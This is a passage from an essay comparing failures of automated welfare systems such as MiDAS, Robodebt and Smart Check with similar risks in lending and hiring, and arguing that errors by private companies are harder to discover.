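Giving people the reasons for a decision would have helped more often. If the student's letter had said "we divided your yearly income by 26", she, a reporter or a lawyer could have spotted the mistake at once. Reasons are of little use to people who never receive them, though, so the first remedy for MiDAS was to deliver its accusations properly and stop treating a failure to respond as guilt.

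Lenders and employers could repeat most of these mistakes. A lender that checks a seasonal worker's stated monthly income against one-twelfth of his tax return makes the same error as Robodebt. An employer running a background check might treat two different start dates for an old job as a lie, much as MiDAS treated mismatches as fraud. Smart Check's problem with unrepresentative data is familiar in lending, since a credit model is trained only on the people the bank approved. A bank that moves into a new market should therefore test its threshold on the new applicants before relying on it.

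The comparison between welfare agencies and lenders has limits. A welfare agency can take money from people who have nowhere else to apply, while a refused borrower can often try another bank. A lender also loses money on every default it fails to predict, so it has its own reason to correct those errors.

But mistakes by private companies are probably harder to discover. People who got a Robodebt letter could see the sum and often knew it was wrong, whereas a rejected job applicant usually hears only that the employer chose someone else. Nobody can use a public records request to get a private employer's model, and applicants who sue may not get the data either, as the Workday case shows. The shortage of well-documented scandals in lending and hiring is therefore weak evidence that those systems work better.
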